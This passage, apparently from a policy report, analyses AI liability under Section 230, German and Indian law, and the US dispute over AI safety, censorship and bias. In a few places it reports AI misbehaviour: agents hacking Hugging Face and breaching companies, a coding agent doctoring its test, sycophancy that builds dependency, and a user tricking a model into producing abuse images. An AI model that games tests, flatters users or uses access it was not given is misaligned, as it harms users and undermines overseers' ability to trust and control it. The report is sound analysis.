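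If the chatbot instead searches the web, finds a blog post that accuses the businessman, and quotes it word for word with a link, the developer's position is much stronger, because the answer closely resembles an ordinary search result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the snippets of other people's pages in Google's results. The remaining doubt is whether Section 230 also protects the choice of which post to quote. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a minor who died after watching a dangerous challenge video, the Third Circuit treated the platform's recommendations as its own expression and refused protection. Inserra thinks the decision was wrong, and the Second and Ninth Circuits have protected recommendation algorithms. But a court that followed the Third Circuit could hold a chatbot company responsible for picking that post out of thousands.

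A summary that distorts its source is a harder case. Suppose a blog post reported that the police questioned a businessman and cleared him, but the chatbot's summary says he was convicted. Under the material contribution test the developer should lose, because the model added the defamatory claim. The developer could still cite *O'Kroley*, where a misleading Google snippet ran Colin O'Kroley's name together with an unrelated child-indecency case that came just before his in a list. But Google had only excerpted other people's words, whereas a language model writes a new sentence.

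A user may also share authorship, especially one who tricks a model into producing something illegal. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. In a March 2026 lawsuit that may test this, three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). If a user supplied the photograph and the request, xAI can blame that user, even though its model made the image.

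### Gorsuch's remark and a bill to settle the matter

The best-known judicial comment on who is the author of a model's answer came in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), in which the family of a victim of an Islamic State attack sued Google for promoting the group's content. During oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and said that such material "is not protected". Lawyers often quote this, but it was one justice's remark, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

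Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, agree with Gorsuch. Cox told the Washington Post in 2023 that Section 230 "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that somebody later challenges as illegal, according to *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. A sponsor's opinion decades later doesn't bind a court either. But even Inserra, who wants protection for AI companies, thinks many judges will probably see generative AI as creating content.

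The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill (S.1993), would have removed the doubt by statute. But it defined its exclusion by technology rather than authorship. It covered cases involving the "use or provision" of generative AI, which could include the accurate quotation from the blog. A conventional search engine could show the same sentence and keep its protection. Brown calls a blanket exclusion a big mistake for a similar reason. Responsibility will depend on the application, the user's requests and the developer's safeguards, and Brown would leave courts to work out the details.

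### For and against protection

Reason and Cato argue mostly from what would happen to the industry if Section 230 did not cover what a chatbot makes up, and neither claims that it clearly does. Brown expects some companies, especially small ones, to withhold useful tools because the legal risk is too great. Inserra adds that even if developers eventually won in court, the litigation would be slow and expensive, while Chinese competitors carried on. He suggests that AI may need further legal protection of its own. The law professor Jess Miers, whom Brown interviewed, thinks the present immunity does not apply but expects a new one designed for mixed authorship.

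Inserra's evidence from the platform era includes a 2019 study by Masnick, which found that 28 per cent of social media startups succeeded under Section 230, compared with a little under 8 per cent of digital music startups, which faced a much less protective copyright law. Music companies also had to deal with record labels and pay for licences, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of liability. It is even weaker evidence of how liability affects companies that make their own content.

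The case against Section 230 protection starts from the statute's wording. "Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output," the law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal. Miers offers a reason to think so, describing chatbots as tightly controlled systems whose output expresses their developers' own editorial framing. That may overstate the developers' control, since Google cannot predict every answer its Gemini assistant will give, but a company can be responsible for something it built even if it did not foresee each result.

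The most serious objection comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote in 2023 that immunity for a model's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". Section 230 normally shields the platform and leaves the victim free to sue whoever wrote the post, even if that person is hard to find, but there is no such person when a model invents the story.

A developer can also win in court without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely connected a radio host with an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI chose not to rely on Section 230, Tran writes, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would take the output as fact given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI was not negligent because it had worked extensively to reduce errors.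 Careful developers may therefore need immunity less than its defenders believe. But the court's reasoning gives companies an incentive to print disclaimers as well as to reduce errors.

### From publication to product

Many plaintiffs now avoid the authorship question by suing over the chatbot's design. The approach comes from platform litigation. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a negligent-design claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because Section 230 did not shield the company's own design choices.

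*Garcia v. Character Technologies* brought the approach to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pass as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The companies replied that the output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The ruling only lets Garcia try to prove a design defect, so Tran goes too far in describing the court as having resolved the matter as one.

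The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, also brought product liability claims. The first four counts of their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

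Lawler (2025) reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* that OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product and argued that Section 230 blocked the claims. This qualifies Tran's April 2026 statement that nobody had materially raised Section 230 over AI-generated text. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with at least eight similar suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

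Whether a chatbot is a "product" is still in dispute. OpenAI denied that it is one in October 2026, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company also argued that a chatbot is not liable for someone's criminal use of factual information.

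Plaintiffs can't always avoid Section 230 by framing a complaint as a design claim. In *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage the posts that incited violence against them in Myanmar, and the Ninth Circuit still applied the immunity. New York's highest court also found social media services not liable for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The harm from a platform's bad design often comes through posts that other people write, whereas a chatbot's harmful words come from the product itself. The design theory therefore arguably fits chatbots better than the platforms for which lawyers developed it.

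### What the Ninth Circuit and the White House changed

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August 2026 matters to AI companies mainly because it affects timing. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect children. The trial judge dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others continue. Meta wanted to appeal before any trial.

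American courts normally allow one appeal, at the end of a case. They make a narrow exception for rulings that an appeal court could not effectively review later, such as the denial of a true immunity from trial. To invoke this exception, Meta relied on Section 230's statement that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read those words as ordinary preemption. The original House bill lacked them, and Congress described the changes that introduced them as "minor modifications". She wrote that it would be surprising if those changes had included an immunity from suit.

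Masnick saw the loss of the law's main benefit, but Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, complains more narrowly that early dismissal has become harder to get. Cope's version is more accurate, because trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start and a company can still ask the judge's permission for an early appeal. The court also avoided deciding what Section 230 covers, as EPIC points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). But an AI developer that loses its first motion may now have to hand over internal documents about training and testing long before an appeal court considers its defence.

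The White House proposed a different kind of protection for developers on 20 March 2026. Under its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, as Tran describes it, states could not hold a developer responsible for unlawful acts that other people commit with its model, but they could still enforce their fraud, consumer-protection and child-safety laws. The framework is a set of recommendations to Congress, so it does not itself change anyone's liability.

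Tran argues that such a standard would avoid the Section 230 question but raise a new one about where a product's design ends and a user's conduct begins. A rule requiring a chatbot operator to have a crisis protocol would probably survive. A broader duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards might look like liability for what users do, and states might avoid writing one. Avoiding the Section 230 question this way could help a developer whose customer used a chatbot to plan a crime, but the person who asked about the businessman did nothing unlawful, so a court would still have to decide whose statement the answer was.

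### Munich: Google's own words

A German court has decided who is legally the author of one kind of AI summary. The judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, concerned AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows with its search results. The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. In January, Google's autocomplete suggested a search for the publisher's name plus the German word for "scam", and that search produced an overview that began with "yes". The overview described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, then advised readers what to do. One of its cited sources, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers.

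The publishers complained by e-mail on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They submitted the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

In court, Google defended itself as a search engine. It said that it displayed other people's information automatically and had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had given search engines that protection in 2018. The Munich judges gave several reasons for not extending it:

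- The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Google could compare the overview with those pages without contacting the people who wrote them.
- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
- The publishers could not sue the linked sites over claims those sites had never made. If Google had to correct only obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy.

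The last reason is close to Volokh's objection. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was a complete statement with no hint that it might be unreliable. They compared it to a front-page headline, for which a newspaper is responsible even when many readers never turn to the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. The Georgia court in *Walters* had accepted a similar argument about what users know, but in that case ChatGPT carried explicit warnings.

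The DSA's protection for hosts did not cover Google, because Google had done more than host. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary. The judges also suggested limiting the theory, so that a duty to check might begin only after a complaint. They did not have to settle the point because the publishers had complained twice.

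The ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, so it is neither a final judgment nor a rule for the whole EU. It forbids Google from repeating the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awards no damages. The judges rejected a few of the publishers' requests and made Google pay 80 per cent of the court costs. Google told the German broadcaster DW that it invests heavily in the quality of the overviews. It also repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

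### India: little help from Section 79

The text of India's Section 79 offers a model developer little protection for generated answers, because it covers other people's information and requires an intermediary that does more than provide access to stay passive. A developer could plausibly meet part of that condition, since a chatbot's user starts the exchange and receives the reply. But the intermediary also must not select or modify the information, and a model selects information when it composes an answer and modifies it when it distorts a source. The developer's best case is the accurate quotation from the blog, but even there the system chose the passage.

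Section 79 fits other companies in the chain better. A social network is still hosting a user's content when somebody posts a chatbot's answer there, and a cloud company that only stores another firm's model can reasonably claim to be passive. Even without safe harbour, a developer is not automatically liable, because the businessman would still have to prove defamation or some other legal wrong.

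### What liability can do for alignment

Liability for output gives developers a reason to fix harmful answers, but the fix can be narrow. By the time of the Munich hearing, Google's overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The injunction covers particular statements about two companies, so Google could comply without changing whatever caused its system to merge two businesses into one.

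Design claims can also extend to how a model was trained. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, as evidence that the company sought to build dependency. A court that takes up this allegation will have to ask what OpenAI rewarded during training and what it knew about the results, which are alignment questions even if the lawyers call them product liability.

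Private lawsuits of both kinds usually need an identifiable victim, and the coding agent's doctored test may not have one. They also usually come after the harm. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reported in September 2026 that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happened. State attorneys general face fewer limits because they can sue over misleading safety claims made to the public. Their complaints cite the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

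A court's main task is to find the responsible person or company. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that, when an AI agent is involved, the federal hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one "accessing" a computer. Techdirt notes that the hard part is working out which person. A judge could identify that person and order compensation for a break-in without establishing why the agent attempted it or whether the developer's next model would do the same.

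## AI safety treated as censorship in the United States

Republicans in Congress, who had spent years investigating social media companies, worried that federal officials were privately influencing the output of AI models. In December 2024, the staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government published an interim report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report extended the platform dispute to AI more openly than most American documents, presenting federal AI safety policy as the next stage of a campaign against lawful speech online.

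### From posts to models

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio, began with social media, investigating whether the executive branch pushed platforms to remove lawful posts. In February 2023, according to the committee, it subpoenaed documents about the platforms' contacts with the government, including the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. A federal judge restricted such contacts that July, but higher courts suspended the order. By March 2024 the task force was talking to the platforms again.

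The staff then named two threats. One, "AI-powered censorship", is the use of AI to find and suppress what people write. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, gives the main example in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The National Science Foundation awarded multi-million-dollar grants to university and non-profit teams for tools that she says would censor speech "at scale". This threat resembles the old dispute, because the speaker is still a person and the software only makes moderation faster.

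"Censored AI" is government influence over what the models themselves produce. Here the staff's timeline puts three kinds of policy in one series: federal guidance on bias, the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, and the testing of models before release. The institute was a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and its job was to develop tests and guidelines for AI. The reasoning that connects the three runs roughly like this:

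1. Officials pressed social media companies, which removed lawful posts as a result.
2. People will increasingly get their information from AI models, so officials who want to control speech will turn to those models.
3. Guidance against "harmful bias" tells developers which answers officials dislike.
4. An agency that examines a model before release can pass on the same wishes in private.
5. Pre-release testing therefore belongs to the same campaign as the pressure on platforms.

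There is some evidence for the first step. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company over Covid-19 posts, though he added that Meta itself decided to remove them. The second step is a sensible prediction. The third depends on what "harmful bias" means, which is a real problem.

The fourth describes something that could happen. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to suggest safety improvements. A company that hopes for government contracts, or fears regulation, may find such a suggestion hard to refuse, and critics had said the same about officials' emails to Facebook. The agreements show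 that officials had a way to apply pressure, but not whether anyone used it to change a model's political answers.

The last step, which treats testing for dangerous capabilities as control of speech, is the weakest. A tester who checks whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent wants to know what a person could do with that help. The test does affect what the model writes, since the developer may train a model that can help to refuse, and an official used to arguing about deleted posts may see another deletion. But while officials from the two parties might well disagree about how a model should discuss gender identity, they would hardly disagree about whether it should help make a nerve agent. A test for whether a coding agent falsifies its own score is even further from censorship, since the agent's edit expresses no opinion that anybody could suppress.

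A Senate Commerce Committee document also accuses CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, of censoring social media, and warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" are now turning to AI. Congress created CISA with wide bipartisan support to protect national security, so the document urges lawmakers to consider the agency's history before creating agencies for AI. It recommends, among other things, more transparency about what federal agencies communicate to private companies. This would address the censorship complaint by exposing any official who pressured a developer over a model's answers about elections, without stopping tests of whether models can help make chemical weapons.

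### What the concern gets right

The complaint about political bias had some basis. Google said Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis because the company had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. This was misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the system applied its training in cases its developers had not intended. It was also political, because the system over-applied a social aim, so critics who called it bias and engineers who called it a training failure could both be right.

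Refusals were uneven too. In early 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write an admiring poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. A consistent slant across millions of conversations could matter a good deal, even though one refused poem matters very little. Users who see only their own conversations would have trouble noticing such a slant.

"Harmful bias" is also a vague term. It could describe a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, a medical model that makes more mistakes on dark skin, or a chatbot whose answer about immigration offends somebody. An engineer can measure the error in the first two cases, but the third requires a political judgement. Guidance that uses one phrase for all three gives officials a lot of discretion.

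These examples reflect a broader argument that alignment is itself a form of viewpoint control. Developers align a chatbot partly by rewarding some answers and penalising others. The same procedure can teach a model to refuse to help with a weapon, to avoid praising a politician or to call a historical claim false. Somebody has to choose which answers to reward, and a government that made that choice would be directing what very many people read. Developers can't avoid the problem by skipping this training, because the model would still reproduce any slant in its source text.

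This seems right about contested questions of value, but much less convincing about systems that deceive their testers or use access they weren't given, because developers of any politics want to prevent both. Honesty falls between these cases and is harder to judge. Nearly everyone who works on alignment wants models to tell the truth, but training a model to be truthful about vaccines or elections means deciding what is true, and officials and platforms clashed over those same subjects. People who remember a platform removing a claim that later looked more plausible have a reason to distrust any official who offers to help decide.

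### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the sixteen letters

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials over pressure on platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. It held that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused particular removals, or that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often begun before the officials contacted them. The three dissenting justices thought one plaintiff was likely to prove coercion.

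People on both sides read too much into the decision. The majority did not clear the officials, because it never decided whether they had broken the law. But the House staff, writing six months later, could not point to a Supreme Court finding of censorship either, and their argument about AI treats the earlier campaign as established fact. The decision also suggests that a good case about AI would need a request from an official, a change to a model, and evidence that the request caused the change.

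To find that evidence, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies on 13 March 2025 asking for their communications with the Biden administration. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports that the request covered January 2020 to the day Biden left office. It included documents about the moderation, suppression or "reduced circulation" of an AI model's inputs and outputs, and of training datasets and algorithms. A social network can reduce the circulation of a post, but it is hard to see what that would mean for a training dataset.

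The list of recipients is similarly odd. Alphabet and Meta run large platforms, but Engadget points out that Adobe and Nvidia do not run speech platforms, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. The other recipients included Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce.

*Letters*, the House Judiciary Committee's list of its correspondence, records these sixteen documents as letters and marks subpoenas, which carry legal force, separately. Engadget wrongly called the letters subpoenas. The committee sent eight subpoenas about foreign censorship on 26 February 2025 and one to Alphabet about the Biden administration on 6 March. Up to July 2026, the list shows no subpoena that follows up the sixteen letters.

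OpenAI later had to answer a subpoena on a different subject, its communications with "foreign censors" such as the European Commission. In March 2026 Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that they must produce these communications. The companies had already handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). By then the committee was treating AI companies and social networks as one group of targets.

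### The order against "woke AI"

The complaint became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed an executive order on the AI that the government buys. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "an existential threat to reliable AI". AI safety researchers usually reserve "existential" for human extinction. The order cites three failures as evidence: a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings and Founding Fathers in pictures, as Gemini had, one that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and one that would not "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

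Federal agencies may now buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and bars its developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

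Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the principles into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything;
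- training that affects whether answers are factual;
- the outputs that "content moderation and safety filters" block;
- changes made to satisfy a foreign government;
- the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics.

The last of these would probably have caught the Biden and Trump poems. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on putting the principles into new contracts.

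Many of these are good alignment questions, because a developer's intentions enter a model through training, standing instructions and evaluations. But the vocabulary comes partly from platforms. Vought used "content moderation" for a company's limits on its own product, and asked about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) only as a protection against bias. He acted through ordinary procurement, so he borrowed grievances and terms from the platform fights more than law. His memo also did not cover agencies' work on general testing and red-teaming standards, so the campaign against bias did not restrict testing for dangerous capabilities.

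But a rule against ideological bias also directs what models say. It shows developers which answers officials dislike, which is what the House staff had complained the Biden-era guidance did. Vought wrote of "harmful ideological biases", one word away from the phrase that Republicans had found vague. The order names a single dogma, and all of its examples of failure offend the same side of politics. Both presidents wanted to keep some kind of bias out of the models, but Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes Trump's position as the inverse of Biden's, whose order had warned that AI could deepen discrimination.

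In a letter, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged AI companies to fight it. He has some support from platform law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". But the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and courts have yet to settle whether a model's output counts as speech. Markey also called the charge of bias factually baseless, which is too strong, since Appel cites studies that found left-leaning answers.

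The order is also milder than its title. It says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market and lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or specifications. When Vought restated that principle, he left out the words "such as DEI". Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model. The firm still considers it the most significant federal regulation of AI so far, because the US government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can change how companies build products for everyone.

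Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticizes the guidance as too weak because vendors can evaluate themselves and existing contracts get "a free pass". The second objection is a little unfair, since under the guidance agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them. But self-evaluation is a serious gap, because a developer that doesn't know its model has a slant will sincerely report that it has none.

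### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which his department dealt with elsewhere. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name reflected what the team had always worked on. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also insisted that its focus had been security from the start.

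That is only partly true, because the institute's original 2023 plan listed effects on society among the things it would evaluate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on people, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The timing is only weak evidence of American influence here. Days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation, and neither country signed the summit's declaration, according to a second Fortune article (2025). But Kyle did not describe the institute's earlier work as censorship, and he sent questions of bias to other programmes in his department without suggesting that government should not address them.

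In Washington the change was more hostile. In early March, NIST sent new research terms to the outside organisations that worked with the American institute. Biometric Update reported that the terms removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. Fairness was at least connected to the argument about viewpoints, but safety also covers weapons and loss of control. The deletions don't prove that anyone stopped the work, but researchers who depend on the agency's goodwill will notice them.

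On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, given in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He did not name anything the institute had censored. In the same statement, he told the centre to test models for national security risks, starting with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged that the centre's main role looked more or less the same.

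Lutnick repeated the House staff's argument as the reason for the new name, but he kept most of the testing that the staff had treated as suspect in their timeline. If he had believed that pre-release testing was censorship, he would presumably have ended it. More likely, he changed the name because "safety" had become a partisan word, and kept the testing because checking models for weapons risks was not a partisan issue.

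The two governments' instructions differ more on misalignment. Kyle, citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. In his statement, Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. He did not ask the American centre to study deception in American models, though it could still do so because its general task includes finding threats in systems built at home.

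### The testing that survived

Kyle's institute kept its tests for chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and he told it to examine models from any country, whether open or closed. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on dangers such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The work on child sexual abuse concerns what models output, so the institute still deals with content and has given up only the subjects that political parties fight over, bias and free speech.

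American testing grew in 2026, under names that avoid the old word:

- In May, NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside partners, dropping "Safety" from the title, and restarted its group on chemical and biological security.
- In July it introduced a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas with data of its own, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).
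- In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. It came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, Stanciuc noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).
- In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks meant for government agencies and made with the renamed centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the centre's initials with an extra S. Scale AI was one of the sixteen companies that had received Jordan's letter.

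WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the administration planned to remove the word "misinformation" from federal AI safety guidelines, along with DEI and climate change. Yet one of the consortium's six groups still works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. Officials who distrust the word when an agency applies it to the public apparently accept misinformation as an engineering problem when the reader is a government analyst.

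The August framework is awkward for anyone who took the House staff's fourth step seriously, because the staff feared what officials might ask of developers in private. When the White House finished the framework, it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). NIST had at least announced its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and described their purpose. There may be good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since a developer could train a model to pass it, but secrecy also makes it harder to check that officials are asking only about hacking.

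A test of hacking ability also can show only whether a model is able to break into a company's network, not whether it would do so unasked. The summer's breaches raised both questions. The second is about the model's goals, and a model that would break in unasked can get the same score as one that wouldn't.

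## India: labels, takedown deadlines and conditional immunity

India has no general AI law, and its government has dealt with AI mainly by amending the rules for intermediaries. The same document may therefore set out the duties of a company that offers a video generator and those of a social network, with the same penalty for ignoring them. Indian officials have borrowed platform law itself, including its definition of a regulated company and its takedown deadlines, whereas American senators mostly just mentioned social media when they talked about AI.

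### A chatbot's answer about the prime minister

In February 2024 a journalist on X accused Google's chatbot Gemini of bias. Asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. It gave no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, replied to the journalist that Google had directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the intermediary rules and several provisions of the criminal code (Udayavani's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024)).

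Rule 3(1)(b) lists material that an intermediary must make reasonable efforts to keep its users from posting. But Gemini wrote this answer, not a user. Chandrasekhar was applying a rule about other people's speech to a company's own product, which is a clear example of platform framing. There was also an alignment problem in the complaint, because Gemini treated similar questions differently. It discussed the charge of fascism against one leader but avoided it for two others, and only someone who examined its training could find out why. Chandrasekhar, however, objected that the answer broke the law, and Google could fix that by blocking questions about Modi.

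A week later, on 1 March, with a general election weeks away, the information technology ministry, MeitY, issued an advisory to intermediaries and platforms. According to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies needed the government's explicit permission before offering "untested" or unreliable AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". They also had to warn users, perhaps in a pop-up, that the output could be wrong, and label material that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake. They were not to let AI discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, and they had 15 days to report what they had done.

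The permission requirement went beyond ordinary platform law, which doesn't require a licence to open a social network. It could have led officials to consider alignment, since a ministry that can refuse permission can ask how a model behaves in tests. But the advisory did not define "untested", so a company couldn't know what testing would satisfy the ministry. Chandrasekhar then said on X that the advisory applied to large platforms, not startups, a limit the document did not state.

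On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. It dropped the permission requirement and the status report, kept the labels and the warning about elections, and said that users as well as companies could face prosecution. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the reversal as a sign of agility. That reading is generous because, although the ministry corrected its mistake within a fortnight, it had first demanded that companies seek permission through a document that, as IAPP points out, had no binding force under Indian law.

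### What the amendment of February 2026 requires

The ministry turned to binding rules two years later. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) appeared in the official gazette on 10 February and took effect ten days later. They introduce the term "synthetically generated information", or SGI. It means audio or visual material that somebody has made or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for genuine. The definition leaves out three kinds of ordinary work:

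- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, if it does not materially change the meaning;
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical examples, unless the result is a false document;
- translation, captions and other aids to access or search that do not manipulate any material part of the original.

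AI-generated text is not SGI, as Freshfields notes, so neither Gemini's answer about Modi nor a chatbot's false claim that a businessman went to prison would need a label today. Officials can still order a platform to remove unlawful text under the older parts of the rules. But when Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in the ministry, told Parliament about the threat from deepfakes in August 2026, he included text in that threat, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

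An intermediary whose service can help people make or share SGI must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop unlawful uses. The rules name four kinds of forbidden material:

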